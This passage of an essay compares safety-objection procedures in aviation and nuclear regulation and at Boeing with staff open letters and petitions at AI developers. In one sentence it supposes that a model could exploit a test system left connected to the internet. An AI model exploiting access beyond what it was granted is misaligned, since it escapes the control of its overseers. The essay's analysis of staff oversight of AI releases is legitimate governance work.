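3. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept the report and what to do about it. Members need not think a decision ideal, but each must find it acceptable, and their own organisations should not overrule them. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.
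4. If they accept it, the FAA takes no action against her. The airline may not use the report to discipline her, although it may act on evidence that it obtained independently. She may have to retrain, and she loses her protection if she doesn't complete the training.
5. If the instruction or a company procedure caused the mistake, the committee can recommend a change. The airline may refuse, but the programme's manager must record the reason.
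6. The committee replies to her when it closes the case, and she can ask about its progress before then.

The programme excludes reckless and intentional violations, along with anything an employee did outside her job. It also excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and the FAA and the airline can use those reports against her. The committee may reject a report if she has made the same mistake before and the earlier correction failed. It can still accept a late report if it would not otherwise have known about the event.

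Airline staff filed about 220,000 reports through the programme in the four years from October 2008, according to AviationPros' *Looking for the Big ASAP Success Story*, and the number rose by 20 per cent a year. At that rate, reports would have risen from about 41,000 in the first year to 71,000 in the fourth. Flying did not become more dangerous at anything like the same rate. No crash of an American airline's passenger jet killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, though better equipment and training also contributed to that record.

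By 2011, 62 of 94 airlines took part, according to FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011). When the FAA asked participating airlines what they gained, they most often mentioned information they could not have obtained otherwise. The reasons for staying out included the company's small size or limited resources (13 answers) and disagreements between union and management (four answers).

Pilots' unions have also withdrawn from safety reporting programmes. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) reports that pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways ended their programmes in disputes over how pilots who filed reports had been treated. Delta's pilots had left in December 2006 for similar reasons and returned just over two years later. Many pilots regarded even extra simulator training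 as a punishment.

A company hotline gives staff no comparable power, because individuals quietly stop using it and management may never learn why. When a whole group of pilots withdraws, the airline has to deal with their complaint or do without their reports. But using this power puts passengers at some risk, because the reports stop in the meantime.

The committee's independence can fail too. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso died while working on an engine that two pilots were running at the gate. The pilots filed a report within 24 hours and the committee accepted it. The FAA's member had once flown for the pilots' airline, and he later told the airline about another inspector's confidential complaint over the decision. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also found that airlines kept reporting the same problems and remedies from one quarter to the next,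 so collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone fixes the causes.

An AI developer could copy most of this approach for handling mistakes. An engineer who had left a test system connected to the internet could tell a joint committee without fear of being fired, and the company might disconnect it before a model exploited the connection. The employer would have to grant the immunity, because AI researchers have no licence for a regulator to take away.

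ASAP would do less for a researcher who thinks a release should be delayed. She has made no mistake, so she doesn't need immunity, and her managers already know the facts but disagree with her about what to do. The programme could present her reasons to a union and a regulator and make the company record why it refused to delay, but an airline can still reject the advice of its ASAP committee.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

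At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, an employee who thinks the agency has made a wrong technical, legal or policy decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A union represents most of the agency's staff, but the procedure does not depend on the union.

The agency expects an engineer to talk to her supervisor first. If they still disagree, she files a document setting out the agency's position, her own, and what could happen if the agency is wrong. A programme manager checks that the dispute belongs in this procedure, since personal grievances go elsewhere. A senior manager then appoints a panel of three, including someone from a list the engineer proposed. After the panel reports, the senior manager gives a written decision, which the engineer can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. The agency can publish the file if she agrees.

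Michael Peck used the procedure in July 2013. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, and he thought a newly discovered fault nearby could cause stronger shaking than the plant's licence allowed for. He wanted the plant to close until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand an earthquake there. The agency rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September. The plant kept running throughout, and Peck stayed at the agency as an instructor.

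Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, waited much longer. In the early 1990s he argued that the agency was too relaxed about cracks in the thin tubes that separate radioactive water from the rest of a plant. One of these tubes failed at the Indian Point plant near New York in February 2000. The following year, a committee of the agency's outside advisers found merit in several of his objections, although it considered the agency's general approach safe enough.

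Both filers got answers from people who understood the subject, and Hopenfeld got some agreement, but neither answer came quickly. The directive that governs the procedure sets target dates, but a difficult case can easily overrun them, and filing doesn't automatically suspend the challenged decision. If our researcher's case took as long as Peck's, the model would have been on sale for more than a year by the time the process finished.

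Staff file very few of these opinions. Peck's was the second of 2013, at an agency with nearly 4,000 employees. Informal discussion may settle most disputes, or people may be afraid to file. A 2018 internal NRC study gives some support to the second explanation. Many employees who had formally disagreed believed that they had suffered for it, through lower appraisals or exclusion from work. With so few filers, and no comparison with how managers rated them beforehand, nobody can tell how often they were right. But colleagues who hear such stories may keep quiet whether or not the stories are accurate.

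Some staff have gone outside the procedure. In 2016 seven NRC engineers filed a public petition, as any citizen can, about an electrical weakness at nearly every American nuclear plant. They asked the agency to make the owners fix it or shut the plants down. A public petition signed by seven engineers was harder to overlook than one opinion in an internal file, and they did not need a union to file it.

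### Boeing

Boeing is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that unions bring safety objections forward. Most of its engineers around Seattle belong to the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), the union that went on strike in 2000, and some also check designs on the FAA's behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it had a union, a regulator and its own reporting channels.

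In December 2015 one of those engineers asked colleagues whether a new flight-control system on the aircraft would be vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, but Boeing didn't change the design. False readings from one sensor set off the system on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes published this exchange in 2020, along with the results of a 2016 Boeing survey. In the survey, 39 per cent of the engineers who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These engineers had answered directly to the FAA until 2009, when they began answering to Boeing managers who were also responsible for delivering aircraft.

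After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and visits to six Boeing sites. By then Boeing had a company-wide reporting channel called Speak Up, but the panel found that many employees did not know which of several reporting systems to use, or when. Some doubted that the company would keep their reports confidential and protect them from retaliation. Boeing could have managers in an employee's own chain of command investigate that employee's report.

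The panel acknowledged that Boeing had reorganised the management of the engineers who act for the FAA, which gave other managers fewer chances to interfere. But the company could still retaliate against the engineers through their pay or layoff ranking.

After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, Boeing said that Speak Up had received over 500 per cent more reports in the first two months of the year than in the same period of 2023. The increase doesn't show whether the factories had become worse or employees had become more willing to speak, though the publicity probably encouraged people to report. Boeing also promised better confidentiality and more updates for employees who file reports.

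In April 2024 SPEEA accused Boeing of giving poor appraisals to two engineers who had insisted, while acting for the FAA, that the company re-examine earlier work on the 777 and 787. Boeing said it had investigated and could not substantiate the claim. When it refused to give the union its report, SPEEA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. An engineer would have found it hard to press the matter that far alone. The union's challenge to the appraisals may protect the next person who objects, but it came about two years after the technical dispute, too late to help settle it sooner.

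The pressure on safety staff seems to have outlasted the reorganisation. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed an engineer acting for the FAA to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the engineer had found that it did not meet the standards. Two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of its own airworthiness certificates.

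The Boeing case shows that union membership is not enough when managers control the technical decision, the investigation of complaints and the pay of those who complain. SPEEA could strike over pay and benefits, but it had no part in deciding how many sensors the system would use. The case does not prove that Boeing would have been as dangerous without a union. Its plant in South Carolina, where production workers have no union, has also had serious complaints about quality.

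### What the better systems have in common

Five features recur in the procedures that work reasonably well: someone independent of the disputed decision receives the objection, a deadline applies, the person who objected gets a written answer, the rules protect that person from punishment, and a regulator can see what happened.

| Feature | Aviation Safety Action Program | Differing professional opinions | AI developers |
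|---|---|---|---|
| Independent recipient | The union and the FAA have seats on the committee | A panel of three, partly chosen from the filer's list, advises a senior manager | Mostly missing: company staff receive objections, and outside assessors have no known duty to |
| Deadline | The FAA's guidance sets none for a decision | Target dates, which hard cases overrun | None at OpenAI for safety concerns; Google appears to promise an outcome in 90 days |
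| Written answer | A reply to the filer, and a record of why the airline refused a change | A written decision with an appeal | No known right to written reasons; California requires monthly updates for some staff |
| Protection | No FAA action, and the airline may not use the report for discipline | A ban on retaliation, which many users did not trust | Company policies, and whistleblowing law for some staff and subjects |
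| Outside regulator | Takes part in each review | The agency is itself the regulator | No regulator approves releases in Britain or the United States; the EU can evaluate models |

AI developers most clearly lack an independent recipient for objections and a regulator that takes part in the process. They have some protection for staff and, in some cases, a timetable. But a timetable designed for investigating misconduct is too slow for a release, so a developer would need to set deadlines by counting back from the launch date. If the launch were 15 working days away, an independent reviewer might have five days to examine a researcher's objection, and the executive in charge another three to answer it in writing. The researcher would then have a week to appeal.

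That week would help little if the company could release the model during the appeal. The miners' committees could stop work in a dangerous section. Neither the airline programme nor the nuclear procedure gives that power to the person who objects, although pilots don't need it from the programme because a captain can refuse to take off. An AI developer could give its reviewer a limited version of this power, such as the right to delay a release once for ten working days. The limit would reassure managers that one stubborn person could not block a product indefinitely, and ten days is often long enough to repeat a doubtful test.

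A developer could introduce all of these features except the regulator, either by itself or by agreement with a union. The union would mainly make them hard to remove. Boeing could rearrange its reporting channels whenever it liked, but an airline that wants its pilots' reports has to keep their union's consent. The FAA's role depends on money and staff, and the agency warned its inspectors in a notice that growing use of the programme would put pressure on its local offices. A government that wanted to offer AI researchers something similar would need to hire people who can judge whether a test of a frontier model was good enough, and developers are already competing for most of them.

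## What collective staff pressure has changed at AI developers

Staff at AI developers have mostly acted together through open letters and petitions, each written for a single dispute. The developers have nothing like the joint committees that review airline incident reports. The table compares seven of the letters and petitions.

| Episode | Demand | Signers and share of staff | Threat to leave or stop work | Response | Did the result last? |
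|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage | About 4,000 (5%) | Some threatened to resign, and several did | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons | The pledge lasted until February 2025 |
| Return of Sam Altman, OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate him and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 (over 90%) | Yes, to move to Microsoft | The board gave way within two days | Yes |
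| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Freedom to criticise without punishment | 13 current and former staff (well under 1%) | None | OpenAI agreed that debate was important | Some demands met later, with other causes |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon AI for mass surveillance and unsupervised killing | Nearly 1,000 at Google (0.5%), over 100 at OpenAI | None reported | Both companies signed Pentagon deals; OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own | Unclear |
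| Classified work, Google, April 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | Over 600 (0.3%), later about 1,000 | None reported | Google signed the contract the same day | No concession |
| Computer tracking, Meta, May 2026 | End the recording of staff's computer use | Over 1,600 (about 2%) | None reported | Pauses of up to 30 minutes, and exemptions on request | Meta later suspended the programme for another reason |
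| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US government help in building tools to slow AI | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386 (perhaps 8–10%) | None | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Undecided |

Google's percentages for 2026 are shares of its whole workforce, about 187,000 people according to Lee (2026). Most of them do not build AI models, so the percentage among those who do was probably much higher.

### Threats to leave

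OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later nearly all the staff signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The board soon agreed to his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had good reason to believe the threat, because the staff could easily have carried it out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had already offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Staff also stood to lose money if the company fell apart, since it was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Senior managers signed too, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, so junior engineers risked little by adding their names.

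A group that wanted to delay a release would have almost none of these advantages. A rival is unlikely to hire a company's entire staff because they want more testing. The delay might lower the value of the signers' shares, and their managers would probably oppose it. The 2023 letter was also not a safety objection. Its main effect on safety was probably to weaken the board, the only body that could overrule the chief executive. The episode shows that a developer will give in when nearly all its staff threaten to leave, but it is little evidence of what a developer would do if only one in ten threatened to leave.

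Google's staff succeeded in 2018 with a much weaker threat. About a dozen people resigned over Project Maven, too few to damage a company with some 85,000 employees, but their resignations may have worried managers about recruitment. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from staff and the public has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort people have put into it. He thinks this is partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent.

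That explanation fits 2018 better than 2026. At least four people who resigned from Google in 2026 cited its military work, and the company kept the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that current and former employees think they have lost leverage since Maven. They blame layoffs and the expectation that AI will replace engineers. Google's ordinary engineers may have lost more leverage than the few researchers whom rivals are trying to hire.

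### What it would cost the company to agree

Giving up Maven also cost Google little money. Press reports at the time put the contract at no more than about $15 million a year at first, roughly 0.01 per cent of Google's revenue, although executives hoped it would grow to $250 million.

By 2026 a company could lose far more by refusing the Pentagon's terms. When Anthropic insisted on contractual limits, the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Nolan reports that only Anthropic had refused such terms, so Google would have been nearly alone if it had refused too.

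The April letter also left managers little room for compromise, because Google could not satisfy the signers by tightening a clause. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the signers reasoned that Google's own representatives cannot know how the military uses its models on a classified network, so the company could rule out harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work. This is a strong argument, since a limit that nobody can check does little to prevent those uses.

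Staff pressure won a small concession from Meta, which lost some training data but kept its programme for recording employees' computer use. In April 2026 the company announced that it would install software on US employees' work computers to record keystrokes, mouse clicks and screenshots for training AI. Its head of technology, Andrew Bosworth, said that nobody could opt out, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Two months later, after a petition had gathered more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time. They could also ask to leave the programme entirely, as Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports.

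Later in June, Meta suspended the whole programme because a security fault had exposed the recorded data to other employees. Meta said it had no sign that anybody had improperly looked at the data. The petitioners had objected on security as well as privacy grounds, according to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Staff had warned about this kind of risk and won a partial concession, but the programme stopped because of the fault. A safety objection at an AI developer could easily have the same result, with a partial concession at first and a full stop only after the problem occurs.

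A request that an employer can afford can still fail if the people making it have nothing to withhold. In April, more than 600 workers laid off by the software company Oracle asked for better severance pay and longer health cover. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. Bansal reports that the workers sent individual letters too, and nothing happened.

### Requests that management already favours

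Pacing the Frontier got the warmest response of the seven, and its signers asked the companies for nothing immediate. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI if that became necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted a pause to be possible later but did not want one now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

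Managers had their own reasons to like the idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among the industry's leaders that each company might prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but none wants to be the only one that slows. A government scheme that bound every developer would remove the danger of slowing alone. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said, in an interview released on the day the letter came out, that companies might have to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter, while Meta declined to comment. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said only that the world might need to slow development "at some point".

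Several executives also signed the letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders among the signatories. The letter was therefore closer to a joint appeal by staff and managers to Washington than to the usual kind of staff pressure on management.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes an online copy of the signatory list, which at launch had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 signers (267) withheld their names, even though their own chief scientists had endorsed the request. Some may have worried more about strangers online than about their employers.

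By October the total had reached 1,386. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, had guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading developers. Her guess implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, so she must have left out most of Google and Meta. By early May, about five times as many people at Google had signed against classified work as signed Pacing the Frontier at its launch, so the number of signatures does not explain which requests managers welcome.

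The "Pacing the Frontier" petition won some political support. US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it a week later and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged developers to cooperate on pacing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei's essay on slowing down and the companies' promises to let in outside evaluators followed that month, but the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation may have done more to prompt them than the petition did.

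Its signers did not get a slowdown in the following months. In November, researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models, and some researchers wanted to pause training, according to Axios reporting summarised in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*.

The signers include Coxon, Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, all of whom had resigned by the end of October. These five resignations among more than a thousand signers don't establish the overall attrition rate, but they show that some employees left even after management endorsed the collective appeal they had signed.

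### Timing

The contract that staff protested in 2018 was soon due for renewal, so Google could end the work by not renewing it. In April 2026, the staff letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came too late, because the company signed that year's contract the day they sent it. Google described the 2026 contract as an extension of an agreement from the previous November.

Google had told staff little that would have let them act sooner. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal even in May, because the company had never clearly announced the negotiations or the contract. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Alex Turner knew about the negotiations, but he was working largely on his own.

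Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that staff at the two companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking their leaders to stand together and keep refusing what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. OpenAI nevertheless made its own deal with the Pentagon that month. After staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

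Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance that Google's lacked. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee. If the difference is real, the uproar over OpenAI's deal may have helped to produce it, as Google faced much less public criticism over its own. But OpenAI was losing customers as well as facing staff complaints, and nobody has separated the two effects.

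The losing side in this dispute continued to press its case. By March nearly 900 people had signed the letter, and employees of both companies then supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government in a court filing, according to Fortune (2026). The filing gave them a way to influence the outcome that did not depend on their managers.

The Right to Warn letter is harder to judge because the results of its demands took years to emerge. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the letter. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who raised safety concerns or silence them with contracts. They also wanted an anonymous way to report risks and a culture of open criticism, according to Engadget.

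OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' vested shares a few weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused that change. Both OpenAI's policy and California's SB 53 now provide for anonymous reports, but some of DeepMind's British contracts still banned criticism for life in October 2026. The letter may have helped by turning a general complaint into a list of terms that companies and legislators could adopt. Thirteen people did that without a strike or a majority, which suggests that a specific request can matter more than many signatures when the aim is to change rules over several years.

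### How long the results lasted

Google at first went further than the Maven protesters had forced it to go. Later in 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, much more than Maven, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles.

Google weakened its promise gradually. According to The Next Web, before signing the classified deal, Google won a share of a later $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, removed the language on weapons from its principles and made Gemini available to three million Pentagon personnel. None of these steps was as easy to rally against as the work on drone footage had been. Staff also had no right to be consulted when Google dropped the pledge, and many of the people who had fought for it had presumably left.

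Altman's return lasted longer, at least in part because it changed who held power. Once the directors who opposed him had gone, keeping the result required no further decision. A promise about weapons, by contrast, depends on managers choosing to keep it with each new contract. Meta could likewise have removed its pause button in the next software update.

### What the episodes reveal about a permanent body

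These cases are a poor guide to what a union or staff council would achieve, partly because they are the famous ones, and Maven is famous because it was unusual. Emily Mazo, who studies technology workers at Columbia University, told Bansal that workers who protested over social issues before 2019 mostly met retaliation or silence.

News coverage could also miss successes. Suppose staff at AI developers raise 40 collective objections in a year. Managers quietly accept 15, and staff take seven of the rest to the press and win two of those. Someone who reads only the news would see a success rate of 29 per cent (two in seven), although staff got their way in at least 17 of the 40 cases, or 43 per cent. If managers had quietly accepted none, the news would be the same, but the true rate could be as low as 5 per cent.

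None of the signers had bargaining rights, so their employers could refuse to meet them. A recognised union could have insisted on talks, though probably not about military contracts. A permanent body could have asked about the Pentagon talks months before April and protested on the day the weapons pledge disappeared. But managers might also have grown used to it and ignored it. These seven cases don't show which outcome is more likely.

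These cases also lack a comparison group. Google signed its contract despite a letter from more than 600 employees, but nobody knows whether the terms would have been different if they had kept quiet. OpenAI might have renegotiated its deal because of its customers alone.

The cases show that staff can organise quickly without a union. In 2026, staff at competing companies signed joint statements, first about military work and then about the pace of AI development. This makes the cooperation Scott Alexander hopes for somewhat more plausible. Nobody has yet tested whether the same people would stop work in support of one another.

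Managers sometimes reverse a decision they have defended in public, even when they have no legal duty to negotiate. Google did so over Project Maven, and Meta made a small reversal over tracking. But since 2018, no staff letter without a serious threat behind it has made an AI developer give up something it clearly wanted to keep.

The record contains almost no collective safety objections to a specific release. None of the seven groups asked a company to hold back a particular model or repeat a particular test. Staff signed many letters, but none of these letters delayed a launch.
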